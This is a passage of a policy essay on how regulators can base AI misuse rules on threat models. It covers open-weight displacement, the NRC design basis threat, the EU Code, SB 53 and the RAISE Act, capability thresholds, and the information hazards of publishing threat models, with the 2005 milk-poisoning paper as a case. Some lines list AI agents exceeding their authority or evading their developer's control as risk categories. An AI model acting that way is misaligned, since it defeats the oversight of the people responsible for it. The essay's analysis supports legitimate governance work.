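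Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can withdraw them. They can also make a restriction harm the people it was meant to protect. Some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The complaint is strongest where open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. If the restricted models are still much better, limiting access denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

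A restriction on a closed model is therefore best understood as a way to give defenders time. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a "defender's window" before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. Both companies have a commercial interest in the idea because they sell security products to defenders, but the reasoning holds without it. A regulator can check how useful the delay has been by counting the serious flaws that defenders have repaired. Because the delay is temporary, the restriction should include a date for reviewing whether comparable open models have appeared.

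Governments could instead try to limit displacement at its source, by setting stricter conditions for releasing weights than for offering a model through a company's own servers. Ben_N favours this, arguing that restrictions should depend on how irreversible a release is and how well the danger has been demonstrated. The Forecasting Research Institute's mitigated scenario went further and kept all frontier weights closed. Either policy would disadvantage researchers who rely on open models, and would work only to the extent that developers in other countries complied.

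Attackers can also change their methods while still using the same model. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to vary their approach and become harder to detect. Quiet monitoring might reveal more about such a user, but the developer has to tolerate some risk while watching. Refusal is the safer choice for a step that leads directly to a serious weapon, while monitoring may do more good for an early step that thousands of students also take.

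Displacement matters least where the bottleneck lies outside the AI system. With the defence at the second step in place, the extortion gangs cause $28.8m of harm if the AI safeguard works fully and $41.4m if half of the added attempts continue. If every gang switches to an unprotected model, the safeguard achieves nothing and the total is $54m, half of what it would be without the defence.

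## Writing a threat model into rules

Once a regulator knows which steps to block, it needs enforceable duties, and somebody has to write the threat model behind them and keep it current. The regulator can write and update the model itself and require companies to withstand the attackers it describes. It can require each AI developer to write a threat model and act on it. Or it can use a threat model once to choose a threshold, then enforce only the threshold.

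To guard against the extortion gangs, a regulator could describe a gang of ten people with a stated budget and require companies to keep such a gang out of their important systems. It could require AI developers to work out how gangs would use their models and publish what they will do about it. It could also require developers to check who their customers are if a model scores above a set level on a hacking test. All three rules could be based on the same threat model, but each would require something very different from the regulator.

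### When the regulator writes the threat model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a "design basis threat" for nuclear power plants, a description of the attackers that every plant must be able to defeat. The public outline, in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to destroy, may come in several groups, and may have help from an employee. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC gives details such as the attackers' numbers and weapons in protected documents, which it shares only with plant operators and others who need them.

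Each operator chooses its own guards, barriers and alarms, and the NRC checks whether they work. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get through the plant's defences. An operator can't excuse a failure by arguing that such an attack is unlikely. The rule doesn't require operators to defeat the forces of an enemy state, and in 2007 the NRC decided against making them defend plants from a hijacked airliner. Because the outline was public, critics knew what to challenge, and they contested that decision in court but lost.

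Under this arrangement, the regulator needs up-to-date intelligence about attackers, staff with security clearance, powers to inspect and test, and enough independence to describe a threat that would be expensive to defend against. In 2006, Congress's auditors reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors said this gave the impression that the staff had considered what plants could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might do.

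An AI regulator could copy the design most easily for safeguards that an attacker has to defeat. It could describe a person with three months, a fixed budget and no special skill at jailbreaks, and require a model's safeguards to withstand testers playing that person. Protecting model weights from theft is even more like guarding a reactor. But the NRC regulates the company that owns the target, while an AI regulator may have no authority over the bank or DNA supplier at the bottleneck. AI also changes much faster than rifles and truck bombs, so the regulator would need to revise the description often.

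The nearest American counterpart for AI covers only part of a threat model. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, the government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Officials finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not released it.

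The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. It also asks NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

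The nuclear example supports the objection, though not quite for the reason given, since the NRC also sets its own standard and judges who meets it. But outsiders can read the outline of the nuclear threat and argue about what it leaves out, whereas they can't tell from the AI threshold whether the agencies had particular attackers in mind, or which ones.

The United States would also struggle to staff a full threat model. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The NSA has far more money and knows a good deal about hackers, but modelling biological misuse requires other specialists.

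### When developers must write their own

The European Union leaves developers to write the first threat model. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names four systemic risks that every signatory must analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models could pose.

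For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. Measure 3.3 then requires it to model the risk from those scenarios, using methods that are at least "state of the art", a phrase whose meaning experts dispute. The signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and compares the result with tiers it has defined itself. Measure 4.1, quoted by the AI-testing non-profit METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires these tiers to be measurable, to refer to the model's capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without that last condition, a model could pass the top tier and no further result would trigger anything.

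A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order mitigations, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission needs less knowledge to require a threat model than to write one, but it still needs enough to recognise a bad one. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it. Much of the protection against such misuse therefore depends on the Code, which is voluntary. They warn that developers' discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the rules, and that governments struggle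 to pay for the necessary expertise. The risk models that the AI Office has ordered from outside contractors should help, because officials can compare them with a developer's threat model and ask about any missing pathways.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A developer can hardly choose such a threshold sensibly without a threat model, though the statute doesn't require one by name.

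The definition of catastrophic risk is a rough threat model. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the AI system at every step, however much damage it does, even though people who direct AI tools are the usual threat actors in models of cyber misuse.

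SB 53 also gives developers an incentive to promise little, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. Unless somebody else sets a minimum, developers with vague thresholds have a legal advantage over those with precise ones.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which could in time build the expertise to question what developers submit. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state measure.

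Federal commitments are weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to set up internal teams and outside audits. The accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, under dates set by officials and the companies in December, the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company will aim to review compliance by that January date.

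Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes this route to self-regulation as positive in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open. One is what the auditors will audit. The accord names areas of danger but apparently no attackers or pathways, so a company could pass its audit with excellent controls against an attacker nobody expects.

Congress may replace some of these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would affect much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. In November, after Democrats won both houses, the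 bill's Democratic sponsor outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance it without her Republican co-author. The administration has also tried to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

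### When the rule fixes a threshold

A threshold reduces a threat model to one test, such as whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software without help. The regulator needs most of its expertise when it chooses the test. Afterwards it has to check that developers ran the test properly and notice when the threshold no longer matches the danger.

So far, developers have chosen their own capability thresholds. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained such thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were the misuse threats that the thresholds most often covered. Google DeepMind explains most clearly how it derives a threshold. It traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities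 that a model would need to cause harm by one of them.

The resulting thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that give meaningful help to a "novice" in creating a known threat, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft would probably call the same person "medium-skilled", since its example of medium skill is someone with a science or engineering education. Microsoft reserves its "Critical" level for models that significantly lower the barriers for low-skilled people or help an expert make a highly dangerous new weapon. A law that required safeguards against helping "novices" would therefore lead the two companies to recruit different people for their tests.

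The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its biological threshold with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. By this test, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold because a competitor had already released a similar one.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, while letting developers adopt stricter ones. For cyberattacks, it finds that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had never set a threshold for cyberattacks and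 dropped them from the February 2026 version of its policy. No other developer had an equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to have reached six weeks after the paper was published.

The proposed common unit is expected yearly harm. An assessor works out how much AI adds to it, much as in the extortion example, and totals the result over all pathways. The assessor then adjusts for the form of release:

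*harm under a form of release = exposure factor × harm with public access*

The factor is 1 when anybody can use the model through the developer's own service. It is lower when the developer admits only approved customers, and it can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would add $2 billion of harm a year with public access, and that the factors are 0.1 for approved customers and 3 for open weights. The added harm would be $200 million with approved customers only and $6 billion with open weights. If the common limit were $1 billion, the developer could offer the model to approved customers but would need more safeguards before offering it to everyone else. This is an advantage over a threshold based on capability alone, which gives the same result for every form of release.

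The numbers for such a rule are hard to choose. The proposal starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If an AI system increased cybercrime by 1%, the added harm would be $5 billion on the larger figure and $166 million on the smaller, so the choice of baseline alone could decide whether the system crossed a $1 billion limit. A regulator also cannot simply reuse the $1 billion figure in SB 53, because it refers to property damage in one incident, while the $500 billion is a yearly total that includes spending on defence.

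The researchers chose the success rates, attack volumes and exposure factors themselves and present them as illustrations. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number. At present the proposal is more useful as a list of evidence an auditor should demand than as a source of figures for a statute.

### Lessons from other industries

Other industries combine these designs. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that mature industries often make risk modelling compulsory and align it with international standards. All five use two kinds of assessment. A deterministic requirement obliges the system to rule out or withstand a specified event, however unlikely, as the design basis threat does for attacks on reactors. A probabilistic assessment estimates the likelihood and harm of many possible events,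 as engineers have done for reactor accidents since the 1970s.

Touzet and colleagues want both for AI, but they concede that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. For misuse, though, some firm guarantees don't depend on the AI system. A bank can ring back before every large transfer, and a DNA supplier can refuse every unscreened order, without knowing how a language model works.

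Touzet and colleagues also sketch a way to divide the work. The regulator requires developers to model risks from scenarios and to account for dependence between the steps, independent experts audit the results, and the regulator compares them with a limit it set beforehand. An AI model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit doesn't get a certificate for release. This seems better than letting developers choose both the estimate and the limit, but it needs estimates good enough to compare with a number. Such estimates exist for some kinds of cybercrime and hardly at all for biological attacks. Touzet and colleagues also leave the most contentious choice, where to set the limit, to policymakers.

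Before a government writes a new rule, it should find out which threats its existing regulators already cover. Researchers in Australia asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess this coverage for five threats, using the method of the UK's national risk assessment. Two of the threats were forms of misuse: people modifying open-weight models to make them more dangerous, and AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks or weapons. The others were unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, and loss of control. The researchers' article in The Strategist, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), reports that 78% to 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, thought current government measures were inadequate. For open-weight misuse the figure was 86%, according to a press release from the campaign group Australians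 for AI Safety, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

Where the gaps fall is more informative than the percentages. The researchers judge Australia's medicines regulator well placed to deal with AI in medical devices, and its aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. But no agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that could contribute to harm in any field. A ban on unsafe medical software, for example, would not cover a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack. The researchers conclude that rules must apply to AI developers, because many of the threats involve their models. This argument is most convincing for open-weight models, because the developer is the last party who can stop their release.

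The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities highest and put the chance of it causing harm within five years at 40–50%. "Harm" meant anything above nine deaths or $20 million in economic cost, which one serious cyberattack could exceed, so the figure includes harms short of catastrophe. If such harm occurred, they expected it to cause between 201 and 1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in damage a year in Australia. The experts knew more about AI than about the daily work of each regulator, and they may have missed powers that officials already have. A regulator could check that fairly easily by asking each agency which step of one pathway it could block.

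### The case for basing rules on threat models

If a rule identifies its threat actor, a company can assess whether its product could help that actor at all. The FRONTIER Act's trigger doesn't take this into account, since it covers any developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its model can do. With a threat model, lawmakers could keep this simple trigger for basic reporting and reserve the expensive duties for models that help the actor at a bottleneck, so that the cost of compliance would bear some relation to the danger.

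Such a rule is also easier to test. Testers can show that a person with a stated budget and three months got past a developer's safeguards, whereas nobody can show that the developer has failed to "manage severe risks". Evidence can also count against the rule itself. For example, the trial with 153 novices would count against any rule that assumed a chatbot makes beginners competent in the laboratory.

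Requiring the government to identify the misuse pathway it wants to block protects companies as well as the public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government can restrict an AI model without publishing its reasons, meeting any threshold or offering an appeal. It fears that a president could use this power to punish a company for its political views. If the government had to name the pathway, a court could ask whether the restricted model had anything to do with it.

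The rule should also be easier to repeal, because the threat model records why it was made. If every DNA supplier began to screen its orders, officials could see which duties on AI developers had been compensating for the lack of screening. Legislatures seldom revisit old laws, so the rule needs a review date that suits the pace of the technology. At a panel in December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a provision in the federal bill that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

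### Objections and replies

People who work from a list of threats tend to stop looking beyond it. Developers build safeguards for the listed pathways and officials check those safeguards, which leaves other pathways unguarded. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, seems to omit cyberattacks directed by humans. Defenders of threat models can reply that the European Code also requires developers to search for risks it doesn't name, and that an agency can revise a list faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

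The reply works, but it weakens one of the arguments in favour. Although testers can check whether a safeguard stops a named attacker, they can't easily check whether a developer searched hard enough for threats nobody has thought of. This is another reason to keep a general threshold on training computation alongside the list.

Critics also complain that developers assess their own work. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds. Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its policy, which shows how easily a company can change a commitment it wrote for itself. A regulator could write the threat model instead, but most regulators lack the necessary knowledge, and the nuclear example suggests that industry would try to influence its contents anyway.

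Independent auditors are the most practical answer. In September 2026, California enacted the first state law with rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The documents auditors receive matter as much as the choice of auditor. Touzet and colleagues distinguish a threat model from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A safety case doesn't aim to cover every serious scenario, so an auditor who sees only the safety case may find each step of the argument sound and never learn which pathways the developer left out. A common minimum threshold would also help, because developers could no longer gain by setting vague ones.

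Harm spread thinly over many victims is harder to fit into these rules. If the invented extortion gangs hit a thousand times as many companies, losses would reach $108 billion a year, but each loss would still be $2 million, far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. Discrimination and unequal access fit even less well, because often nobody intends them, so there is no attacker to describe. Gardhouse and colleagues find the EU's AI Act lacking on fairness and the distribution of AI's benefits.

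Part of this problem comes from how lawmakers define harm, and they could fix it by counting yearly totals, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does. A threat model is the wrong tool for harms without an attacker, which laws on discrimination and consumer protection address better. Fiefia suggested a similar division, in which the federal government would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states kept authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Each state would then have to find its own bottlenecks for fraud. A state that passed its law without looking for them could easily burden every maker of synthetic voices while its banks kept releasing transfers without calling back to confirm them.

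## Judging whether publication would do harm

A rule is easier to defend when anybody can read the threat model behind it, but attackers can read it too. Before publishing, the group that wrote the model has to judge whether it would help attackers more than it helps the people trying to stop them.

### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help others pursue it, because it shows them that their efforts might succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points out how potent a piece of already public information is. Because an attacker has countless ways to do harm, a warning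 about the worst of them makes those easier to find.

A threat model of voice-cloning fraud could create any of these hazards. Before the first such fraud, merely suggesting a phone call to a clerk in a superior's voice would have been an idea hazard. The idea is now familiar, but a report that singled out a neglected kind of payment would draw fraudsters' attention to it. A list of banks whose staff don't ring callers back would be hazardous data, and it would show which defence is weak. Bostrom calls information that makes an enemy stronger an "enemy hazard", as when a burglar learns where a family keeps its money and when it will be home.

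Threat models are especially prone to this last problem because their purpose is to find the steps and defences that matter most. Bostrom observes that the better defenders are at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

His typology has no separate category for combining scattered facts. A threat model might contain nothing secret and still save an attacker months of work finding the facts, discarding the wrong ones and organising the rest. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article that argues for self-restraint, defines sensitive information as knowledge that terrorists could use and would find much harder, or impossible, to assemble by themselves. By that definition, a document can be sensitive even if every sentence in it has appeared elsewhere.

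A warning can also do harm even if it contains no technical detail. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reports that he said his side had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. Removing technical details from those warnings would not have helped, because the general claim that the weapons were dangerous and easy to make caught his attention. The message shows that an attention hazard can be real, though it can't show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have remained unaware of the weapons, and becoming interested in a weapon is far from having one.

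A 2022 case involved an idea hazard. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that an AI model for drug discovery, which normally avoided toxic molecules, could be made to propose them instead. They made none of the molecules, so the experiment tested only the design step. They remarked that they could erase the list of molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate it. By publishing, they warned other drug developers about a danger that many had not considered, but also revealed to everyone else that the approach worked.

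### The milk paper of 2005

The closest precedent for publishing a threat model of AI misuse is a study of a hypothetical attack on the US milk supply. Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison, into the milk. They calculated that potentially lethal doses could reach about 568,000 people. How many would fall ill depended on how soon somebody detected the poison and on whether processors had pasteurised the milk. Wein and Liu recommended better pasteurisation, compulsory testing of milk before delivery, and making the government's voluntary safety guidelines mandatory.

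In the autumn of 2004, Wein had already briefed senior officials from the health and homeland security departments and dairy industry representatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*. When the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had concluded that everything in the paper was already public.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005. Shortly before then, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, wrote to the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, asking him to withhold it. Simonson called the paper a "roadmap for terrorists". His letter, quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, objected to its precise dose information and its detail on "vulnerability nodes" in the supply chain. The department could not forbid publication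 because the information was not classified.

After several weeks of talks, the Academy published the paper on 28 June. Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the journal had made no substantive changes. Alberts (2005) set out the Academy's reasons in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*. He said that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about how much toxin to use, and that everything else in it that mattered to an attacker was already available on the web. He also expected open criticism to make the analysis more reliable over time. If the Academy told only a small circle of officials, he argued, many people who could use the findings would never hear of them.

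Wein also argued that the public can press policymakers to act only if it knows about the danger. He saw no sign that the food industry or the government had begun to take deliberate attacks seriously. Marc Wolfson, a spokesman for the health department, replied that his department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences. *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes him as worried about how the information was "packaged". Alberts's point about the web doesn't fully answer that worry, because the paper presented the facts in a new way even if they were already known.

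The dispute came just before the first meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had created to advise on research that can both help and harm. Alberts suggested that the board use the paper as a case study. Scientific journals had agreed in 2003 to review risky papers for security concerns, and the Academy had reviewed this one. But Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, said the episode showed that editors needed real guidelines. The magazine Reason reported that the chief science officer of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the board he favoured reviewing every life sciences paper before publication. The editor of *Nature* told the board that his group's science journals had not yet rejected any paper on biosecurity grounds.

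The following year, the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) brought together three responses to the paper. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association said the government had raised the same scenario with the industry in 2002, and companies had since improved their milk tanker seals, staff checks and pasteurisation. He wanted a formal system to vet such papers and, where appropriate, prohibit them. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar, disputed the model's assumptions, above all how easily terrorists could get the toxin. David Acheson of the Food and Drug Administration said his agency's analyses had also raised concerns about this form of contamination.

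Detlefsen represented companies that sell milk, and he worried openly that frightened customers would stop buying it. But his account also weakens the case for secrecy. He said that studies from the 1950s and later had found that pasteurisation destroys far more of the toxin than Wein and Liu assumed, though he conceded that neither study was public. If he was right, Wein and Liu overestimated the threat partly because officials had withheld the reassuring evidence, and Wein accused the industry of inaction partly because it had improved its defences "without fanfare".

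The attempt to stop the paper also publicised it. Detlefsen counted coverage in more than 500 newspapers. Some of that coverage would have appeared anyway, since Wein had already described the scenario in a *New York Times* essay in May. But Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

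No such attack on American milk has come to light since the paper was published. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because nobody was known to have tried one before then either. It is equally hard to show that the paper made milk safer, because the industry says its improvements came in the years before publication.

### When publication helps defence

Alberts and Wein's argument applies to most threat models. Many people must act on a threat model, and many of them have no security clearance. Bank managers won't slow down transfers, and legislators won't vote for DNA screening, unless they know why. Critics also need to see the reasoning, as they could with the public outline of the threat to nuclear plants. Capable attackers may already have worked out the same pathway, and if so, secrecy mainly prevents defenders from learning about it.

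How far this argument holds depends on the field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out factors for comparing how much publication would help attackers and defenders. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and whether attackers could understand and use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how many extra people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

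Publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, whereas a deep scientific insight can help even experts who would not have reached it themselves. A capable AI system probably widens the zone, since it can explain a technical document to readers who could not have followed it alone.

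Openness works best in software. A company that learns of a flaw can often write a patch within weeks. The patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Researchers therefore tend to tell the company first and the public later.

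Biological vulnerabilities can't be repaired as quickly. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Even where a vaccine is possible, scientists have to develop and test it, and health workers have to get it to millions of people. A description of how to make a dangerous virus can therefore help an attacker long before it helps anyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be worthwhile where researchers can find an effective treatment in reasonable time. The case for secrecy is clearer for nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

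An invented calculation shows why it matters how quickly companies act. In the extortion example, gangs with AI cost companies $108m a year. Suppose that publishing the threat model immediately makes the gangs 10% more successful, which raises the harm to $118.8m a year. Suppose it also persuades companies to divide their networks, which they would never have done otherwise, and that this halves the harm to $59.4m a year. If every company acts after one year, the harm over five years is about $356m, compared with $540m without publication. If they take more than about four years, publication makes the five-year total worse. If only a tenth of companies ever act, the harm settles at about $113m a year, which is still more than the $108m without publication.

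Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is less like software than AI researchers tend to assume. They discuss a real case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained, and which no software company can patch. From such cases they tentatively conclude that publishing a significant fraction of AI research does security more harm than good. They leave aside the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which could still justify it.

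Their conclusion applies only partly to threat models. They were considering research that can include code and trained models, whereas a threat model gives an attacker no working tool and is written to guide defenders. The voice-cloning case also looks more manageable with a threat model, because people don't have to change how they recognise one another if the bank rings back before it releases the money.

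The contrast with software has also narrowed since 2020. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing discovered that AI can now find flaws faster than people can patch them. A company that could once have repaired a flaw in weeks may now have many others to fix first, which strengthens the case for delaying publication even in computer security.

### How biosecurity experts divide

Specialists who handle this problem every week disagree about it. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, presents the views of 11 biosecurity experts, including government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. Roughly four clearly wanted more openness, and one wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary. Most of the others favoured adjusting what they said to suit the audience.

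The most concrete complaint about secrecy came from an expert who said that when people who screen DNA orders ask the government which sequences are dangerous, officials disclose only some of them. If so, secrecy weakens screening, which in many threat models is the most important defence outside the AI system. Another expert suspected severe mistakes in colleagues' threat models but could not identify them without seeing the information behind the models. When a third entered the field, it was surprisingly difficult to get anyone to say what problem they were trying to solve.

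The expert who most favoured restraint worried about attention hazards, and explicitly included threat models among them. This expert pointed out that in the early 1940s the United States kept the possibility of an atomic bomb as secret as its design. Another cautious expert complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it, but also found it irritating not to be able to discuss important issues.

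Much of the disagreement is about who might read what is published. One advocate of openness argued that an adversary able to exploit advances in biotechnology can already read the literature, and that anyone less able would struggle to use a new idea. That argument leaves out the people between these two groups, who are in the Goldilocks zone. It is sound if there are few of them, but weak if AI is moving many novices into that zone.

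The experts also disagreed about what inspires attackers. One said that exotic stories about killing a billion people from a garage are far more inspiring than the reality, which involves years of work, great expense and a good chance of getting caught. If so, an accurate threat model could deter people by describing the obstacles. The al-Zawahiri message fits that view fairly well, since he was struck by how simple the weapons supposedly were. But it also supports the expert who feared attention hazards, because public concern had alerted al-Zawahiri to the weapons.

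Neither side has much evidence. One of the 11 interviewees said concern about misuse would be overblown if malicious people rarely try very hard, but admitted to having no good numbers on that. The interviews record the opinions of people 80,000 Hours chose and considered trustworthy, so the split among them doesn't show how the whole field divides. Bostrom lists types of hazard without trying to establish how common or serious they are. Better evidence would be hard to collect. If a publication inspires a plot that fails early, the public may never hear of it, and if secrecy leaves a hospital unprepared, nobody can identify the warning it would have acted on. Records seized from failed plotters could show what they had read, but governments hold most of those records.

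### Questions for deciding

With so little evidence, a group can't calculate whether to publish, but it can order its questions to settle the easy cases early. It should first ask what the threat model adds to what attackers can already find. The group should count the work of combining the facts, while allowing for what a widely available AI system would combine on request. If the document adds almost nothing, even by drawing attention, the group can publish it. Authors often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others.

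If the document does add something, the group should ask how specific it needs to be. A legislator considering a screening law needs to know that many biological pathways pass through DNA suppliers, but doesn't need the name of a supplier that fails to check its customers. The milk paper could probably have supported its recommendations with less precision about doses and weak points. But detail also helps critics. Leitenberg could challenge the paper because he could see its assumptions. Where critics need such detail, the group can often show it to selected reviewers without publishing it.

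The group then asks who would gain from what remains. It can go through the threat actors in its model and mark those who could use the information but probably don't have it. It should do the same for defenders, counting only those who would learn something and could act on it. In the voice-cloning case, thousands of banks could act on a public warning. If the flaw is in one company's software, only that company can act, so the group should tell it first.

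The group should next estimate when enough defenders will have acted to outweigh the help to attackers, based on how long similar changes took. A bank might introduce a ring-back rule in a few weeks. A new vaccine, or a law that every DNA supplier has to follow, usually takes far longer, so the group should delay publishing a threat model that depends on either, or keep it general.

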